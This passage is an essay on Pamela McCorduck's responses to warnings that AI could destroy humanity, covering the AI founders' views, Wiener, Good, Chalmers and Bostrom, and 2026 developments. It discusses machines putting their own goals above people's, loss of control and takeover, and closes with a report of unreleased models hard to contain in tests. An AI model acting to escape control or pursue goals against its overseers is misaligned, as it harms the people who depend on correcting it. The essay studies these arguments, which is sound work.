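Her first reason fits the 1970s better than the 1960s. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. A review of old forecasts by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy cites the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that McCarthy started the Stanford AI project in 1963 with the goal of "building a fully intelligent machine in a decade". In *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (2024), Fortune recalled a series by its writer Gilbert Burck, who found AI researchers expecting an era dominated by "intelligent problem-solving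 machines". Burck himself worried, much as Weizenbaum did, that people would hand important moral decisions to the machines. By the time McCorduck recorded her interviews, the founders had had some disappointments, and McCarthy had taken to saying that AI might arrive in four years or four hundred.

Simon and McCarthy thought success was near in the 1960s, but there is little sign that they were more worried then, so the belief that it was far off was probably not the main reason for their calm. Their optimism about technology seems to explain more, at least for McCarthy. "Realist" is an odd word for Simon, since McCorduck herself called his predictions "farfetched".

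Minsky is the main difficulty for her claim, because he raised the possibility of losing control and did not say that it would be all right. In *Scientific American* in 1966, he wrote that it was unreasonable to expect machines to "become nearly as intelligent as we are and then stop". He added that the presence of intellectually superior beings would utterly change what people did and hoped for, "whether or not we could retain some sort of control". The novelist Arthur C. Clarke quoted the passage in Playboy's *The Mind of the Machine* (1968) and singled out the next words, "assuming that we would want to", as ominous.

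A November 1970 *Life* magazine article about Shakey, a robot in California, went further. It quoted Minsky as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky insisted that the reporter had misquoted him, and McCorduck dismissed the publicity about Shakey as "scurrilous". The quotation is therefore poor evidence, although it is close to what Minsky had already published and to what Fredkin told McCorduck.

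Nobody disputes that Minsky warned in 1984, in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's science-fiction story *True Names*, that with machines so powerful "it would require but the slightest accident of careless design" for them to put their goals ahead of ours. His examples came from fiction. In Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands*, robots smother people to protect them from harm, and in Clarke's *2001*, the computer HAL decides that the crew cannot properly appreciate their own mission. Minsky had advised on the film of *2001*. McCarthy would have blamed these machines on the literary problem, but Minsky treated them as examples of bad engineering.

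Minsky never became an alarmist. In 1994 he asked in *Scientific American* whether robots would inherit the earth and answered, "Yes, but they will be our children." McCorduck was right that he did not share Hawking's tone, but wrong if she meant that he saw no comparable danger.

### The warnings they could have read

The founders had warnings available to them. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), published one in the journal *Science*. He argued that people who start a machine they cannot easily stop should be sure that the purpose they give it is the one they really want. Like Newell, he used fairy tales, but he chose ones in which magic grants a wish too literally, and he thought real machines could cause the same kind of disaster.

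Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous checkers program and attended the Dartmouth conference, published a refutation in *Science* the same year. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote. He argued that it had no will and that nothing came out of it that somebody had not put in. Newell's reading of "The Lady, or the Tiger?" is a good answer to Samuel. Even if every result follows from what the programmers put in, they may be unable to predict it. Newell had seen half of Wiener's problem, but in McCorduck's account he used it only to make a point about unpredictability.

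I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, was harder to dismiss as an opponent of the technology. In 1965 he wrote that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon. He said it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote the sentence often drop that condition. Good also called building such a machine "playing with fire", but added that fire had once helped to keep the other animals away. Clarke replied that this time "we may be the 'other animals'". *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of such arguments up to 1993, shows that they accumulated gradually rather than coming from a few people all at once.

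### Three beliefs she ran together

The founders' outlook combines three beliefs, though McCorduck treats it as a single attitude, and the evidence is stronger for some of them than for others. The first is that superhuman machines would come. Simon, Newell and Minsky plainly believed this. McCarthy worked toward human-level machines all his life and was careful about predicting when they would arrive.

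The second is that such machines would be good for people. Only McCarthy told her this without much qualification. Newell thought his enchanted land had to be earned, and he also expected machines to leave people with little to do. Simon thought his beasties would be an improvement on people only if they shared human values. Minsky hoped AI would make up for human failures, but thirty years earlier he had warned that a careless designer could produce a machine that put its own goals first.

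The third belief, that the dangers could wait for later generations, has the least support. The sentence about leaving the problems to the people who would face them is McCorduck's own, and she quotes no founder saying it. Simon, Newell and McCarthy may have thought so, since they spent their time on other things. But it does not follow from the other two beliefs, and Good, who accepted the first and hoped for the second, rejected it. In 1970 he hoped for a thorough discussion of the dangers within ten years. McCorduck spent nearly half of that time interviewing the founders, which put her in an unusually good position to start that discussion.

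## How did she answer warnings that AI could destroy humanity?

McCorduck accepted that AI might one day destroy the human race, but she thought it unlikely and believed that most of the people warning about it were frightened for the wrong reasons. Her answer is spread across an essay, an interview and the last chapters of *This Could Be Important*, and some parts of it are in tension with others.

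McCorduck's view changed over forty years. In 1979 she left AI's future open. For a long time she believed, like most people in AI, that more intelligence was like more virtue, so it was hard to see what could be bad about it. In her 2015 essay for the website Edge, *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, she expected AI to exceed human intelligence in speed, breadth and depth, and she allowed that anything so large would bring "disadvantages, even perils". She thought people were building it in the hope of saving themselves as a species. "We're trying," she ended. "We could fail." In 2019 she wrote of her "present deep misgivings", though most of these concerned companies and governments rather than machines taking over.

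### The male gaze

In the mid-2010s, newspapers ran many headlines like "Killer Robots are Next!" McCorduck attributed the alarm to the threat that AI posed to privileged white men. "These guys have always been the smartest one on the block," she told friends. As far as she knew, none of them had offered to give up his smartphone. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, she recalled that when she suggested this explanation to Feigenbaum, he laughed and said he hadn't thought about it that way.

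This was her earlier explanation, wounded pride, now applied specifically to men. In *Can machines think?* (2001), McCorduck had blamed "Western intellectuals who took their identity mainly from their intelligence" without mentioning their sex. For the new version she borrowed from the film critic Laura Mulvey, who argued in 1975 that most films adopt a male gaze, telling the story from a man's point of view and soothing men's anxieties about women by keeping the women passive. McCorduck found that she could replace "women" with "AI" in many of Mulvey's sentences. On this reading, alarmed men want AI to remain an object, because a machine that acted for itself would threaten their control.

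She may well have been right about some of the men, but their motives, like Weizenbaum's, do not show that the warning was wrong. Men who feared women's independence were wrong about the danger. The comparison with them assumes that an independent machine would not be dangerous either, which is what McCorduck and the alarmed men disagreed about.

The theory also fails to distinguish the people who feared AI from those who didn't. The four founders were men used to being the cleverest in the room, yet McCorduck admired their calm. She cited a 2019 New York University study which found that men made up more than 80 per cent of AI professors and women only 18 per cent of authors at leading AI conferences. Given those proportions, most experts on either side would be male.

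Some of the worried people she quoted were women. The software engineer Ellen Ullman told her interviewer that "in some ways we've lost agency", because algorithms had begun to create new algorithms and nobody could fully understand the result. Mary Shaw, a software expert at Carnegie Mellon, thought driverless cars were moving too fast toward full automation. Both feared that people were losing control of software, though neither was predicting extinction, and McCorduck took them seriously. Mary Shelley, another woman, created Victor Frankenstein and his fear for the human race.

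McCorduck cheerfully admitted that she had a motive too. Over wine, she blurted out to the painter Harold Cohen that she had wanted there to be something besides male intelligence. People had told her that women mustn't be too smart and that her most valuable asset was her typing speed. In her view, a thinking machine would show how stupid those ideas were. If motives settled the question, hers would count just as heavily against her optimism.

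### Adding machines and the Singularity

McCorduck said on the podcast that she was "not a big fan of the singularity" as Ray Kurzweil presented it. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, had predicted in 2012 that AI would reach human levels by about 2029 and multiply our civilisation's intelligence a billion-fold by 2045. She objected to the idea that machines would overtake people once and for all at a single moment. She said machines had been smarter than people in some ways ever since the adding machine.

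Many others shared her view. *The Singularity*, another essay on Edge, compared the idea to an urban legend and listed Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and the philosopher David Chalmers among its "illustrious converts".

McCorduck had already replied to Chalmers in 2012, when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to an article of his. In *The Singularity*, his reply to all of them, Chalmers put her among the eleven or so who leaned toward a singularity or at least discussed it sympathetically. In a note to the memoir, McCorduck wrote that the idea had "always struck me as simplistic". By her own summary, her 2012 response gave the advice she later credited to the founders, to leave the problem to whoever faced it. Perhaps she thought the idea crude but the possibility real, though her "always" seems to be hindsight.

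Chalmers defended a version that does not need a dramatic moment. He argued that human-level AI would arrive within centuries, unless something like a catastrophe or a decision not to build it prevented it. AI above the human level would follow within decades, and within further decades AI would be as far beyond the cleverest people as people are beyond mice. This would happen because a machine better than people at designing machines could design one better than itself, and so on. An adding machine is not a counterexample, because it cannot design a better adding machine.

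This argument depends on each gain in intelligence producing a comparable gain in the next machine, a weak point that Chalmers himself identified. He admitted that he had no conclusive proof that very high intelligence was possible. This would have been a good point for McCorduck to challenge, but she instead cited Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, who argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Chalmers answered a similar complaint from the philosopher Daniel Dennett by arguing that even a measure biased toward human abilities would measure something people care about.

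He also argued against leaving the problem for later, although he was addressing other commentators. If there was even a one per cent chance of a singularity within a century, he wrote, at least a hundred people should be thinking hard about it now. Their thinking might be useless, but nobody could judge that without doing a good deal of it first. McCorduck's advice works only if the people who eventually face the problem have time to solve it.

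### "Who's we?"

When asked "Can't we just pull the plug?", McCorduck replied, "Who's we?" Researchers in many countries had been working on AI for decades, she argued, so nobody could order them all to stop, as somebody could have with a few scientists on a mountaintop in New Mexico. Any nation that gave up AI would fall far behind the others. She thought it would also have to give up computing and go back to index cards in shoeboxes, which "ain't gonna happen."

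This is her best argument, because it is about what governments would do rather than who is complaining. Chalmers had a similar doubt. One of his commentators, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, had proposed an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat smarter than people that would stop anyone from building more such machines until the risks were better understood. Chalmers thought the idea deserved serious consideration but doubted that the world could coordinate well enough, since a single rogue project might ruin everything.

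But the argument shows only that a country loses by stopping alone, which is a reason for rivals to stop together. McCorduck also jumped from giving up superhuman machines to giving up AI, and then to giving up computers. A country could keep its smartphones and medical research and still decline to build a machine smarter than all its people. She also knew of an encouraging precedent for stopping together. She praised AI researchers for modelling a 2009 meeting on the 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where molecular biologists discussed the dangers of their work. Those biologists had suspended some of their own experiments until they could agree on safety rules.

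Elsewhere in the memoir she complained that frightening scenarios sound "as if humans have no agency here". It is odd, then, that she said nobody could stop when someone proposed it.

She did not rule out halting AI research, but wrote that it would need a worldwide consensus, reached carefully over a long period. People who were certain about ethics had often been wrong, and great thinkers once defended slavery. Above all, the decision could not be "the snap judgment of the privileged". She found it unseemly for comfortable people to bar research that might bring knowledge and ease to the majority who had neither. Eric Horvitz, a doctor and AI researcher at Microsoft, had said that 40,000 patients a year died in preventable medical accidents, and that millions of people in India had eye disease that AI could easily diagnose.

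Comfortable people who call for a halt do tend to overlook such losses. But an AI catastrophe would kill the poor as well, and nobody had asked them whether they wanted the machines built. McCorduck required the whole world to agree before the work stopped, but did not require anyone's agreement for it to continue. The benefits to the poor were not certain either. In her chapter on China, she reports that Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher and investor in Beijing, feared AI would rob developing countries of perhaps their only economic advantage, cheap labour.

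### Where she parted from Bostrom

Long before the headlines about AI's dangers, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that there was a substantial probability of machines outsmarting people within fifty years, and that this deserved serious attention. McCorduck agreed. She called his book *Superintelligence* (2014) "crackling" and accepted that a profound challenge lay ahead. When he called meeting it the essential task of the age, she answered "One of them, certainly", and listed saving the planet, preserving democracy and relieving inequality alongside it.

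She disagreed with him that AI was unnatural or inhuman. To her, making it was "quintessentially human, inevitable". She added, without much argument, that "complete control is a brittle illusion".

McCorduck was probably right about the limits of control, since programmers cannot anticipate everything a learning system will meet, as she pointed out when discussing driverless cars. But Bostrom could agree with her and become more worried. If nobody can fully control a superhuman machine, people have a reason to build one more slowly, unless partial control is enough or the machine will behave well without it. McCorduck seems to have hoped for something like this. On the podcast she wondered whether people could give machines ethics and empathy, and said, "let's wait and see what happens."

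She was also less attached to human supremacy than most of the people she was answering. In the memoir, McCorduck expected humans to endure, "but possibly not as the dominant species", and thought their non-biological descendants might someday take that place. This didn't trouble her much, though many of those warning about AI would call it the very disaster they feared.

### Apollo at Stanford, Dionysus in Puerto Rico

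McCorduck preferred a quieter kind of worry. In December 2014 Horvitz and his wife Mary announced a large gift to Stanford for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, known as AI100. AI researchers, philosophers, lawyers and others would report for it every five years. A month later the Future of Life Institute, a group of scientists and citizens concerned about technology, held a meeting in Puerto Rico, and Musk provided $10 million for research. That summer Musk, Hawking and the Berkeley AI researcher Stuart Russell promoted the institute's open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons.

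McCorduck contrasted AI100 with the institute in Nietzsche's terms. She called AI100 Apollonian, meaning rational and measured, and the institute Dionysian, meaning irrational, extreme and partly drawn to destruction. The institute's public face "roared extravagantly of threats, alarms, and catastrophes". She called the letter sloppy and asked who would enforce such a ban, and with what sanctions.

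The question about enforcement was fair, but McCorduck contrasted the two projects unfairly. Horvitz founded AI100, her Apollonian project, but he had also helped to organise the meeting held by the institute, her Dionysian one. He told her that the two had related but distinct goals. The institute had its own experts, including Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook. By her account, it had distributed $7 million in research grants within six months, which does not fit the Dionysian label. AI100 did not fund outside proposals, and its committee had told Horvitz that it did not need more money.

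AI100's first study panel reported in 2016 that it had found no imminent threat to humankind and thought none was likely to develop soon. McCorduck cited this to reassure anxious people. But the panel had looked only fifteen years ahead, and most of those people feared what might come later.

### What worried her more

McCorduck said frankly that subjugation to machines was "possible, if unlikely", as was the destruction of the human race, though both seemed remote to her. When people asked for her greatest worry about AI, she said it was "what we aren't smart enough even to imagine." That worry is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with her confidence that extinction was remote, because nobody can estimate the odds of a disaster they can't imagine.

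The harms she described in most detail were already happening. She had hoped, without quite admitting it to herself, that AI would be free of human prejudice. "How wrong I was," she wrote. Programs trained on millions of human decisions repeated the bigotry in those decisions, and she cited journalists who had found unintentional racism in algorithms used for criminal sentencing.

Privacy was a more personal concern for McCorduck. When she had an illness that her doctors could diagnose but not cure, she considered sending her records to a Silicon Valley firm that claimed to search millions of medical papers for remedies. She decided against it because she no longer trusted Silicon Valley.

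China was her most alarming example of what governments could do with AI. She described a school in Hangzhou that had tracked pupils' faces to detect their moods, and cited a Freedom House report that 38 countries had installed Chinese telecommunications equipment that could be used to follow their citizens. She also repeated a claim that every Chinese citizen received a "Citizen Score" governing loans, jobs and foreign travel. That was an exaggeration, because China had various blacklists and local trials but no single national score. She feared that the wealth from AI would go to a fortunate few, and she liked Lee's proposal that governments pay people for caring, community service and education.

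McCorduck called privacy policy "our tryout" for dealing with AI in general. "We won't get it right the first time, nor the second," she wrote, but each version would come closer. This is a reasonable way to handle privacy or biased software, because a society can survive those mistakes and correct them. It does not work for a machine that might destroy the society on the first attempt, and that difference is the main thing her answer leaves out.

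### Since her death

McCorduck died in 2021, and her technical premises are now outdated. In the memoir she insisted that machine learning could not move from one domain to another and failed if conditions changed even slightly. More than one researcher had told her that it had "pretty much run its course" as a research subject, and she reported AI100's view that general intelligence was very distant. By 2026 general-purpose models built by machine learning could write software, prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and discuss almost anything. Those premises were the closest she came to giving a reason for calling the danger remote, so that judgement now has much less support.

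McCorduck's reply, "Who's we?", has held up better. In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would rise over time, and a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wanted the laboratories to agree on this together. McCorduck would have predicted that, since no company wants to stop alone. But the proposal undercuts her claim that giving up dangerous AI means giving up computing, because it would restrict only the most capable machines.

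The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked for something closer to the worldwide consensus she had demanded. His office said in a statement that same month, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that he wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and that Britain would pursue this through its 2027 G20 presidency. This supports her view that the decision has to be international, but not her view that it can take a long time, because Burnham warned that AI might soon be improving itself without human direction.

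*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, an Axios report from the same month, would have been the hardest evidence for her to accommodate. According to Axios, both companies had unreleased models that were hard to contain or control in internal tests, and some insiders thought that training should stop. McCorduck was evidently right that control is brittle. But these employees are hard to explain as men who want to stamp out a rival intelligence, since they build it for a living. They are certainly privileged, but they would lose much of that privilege if training stopped.
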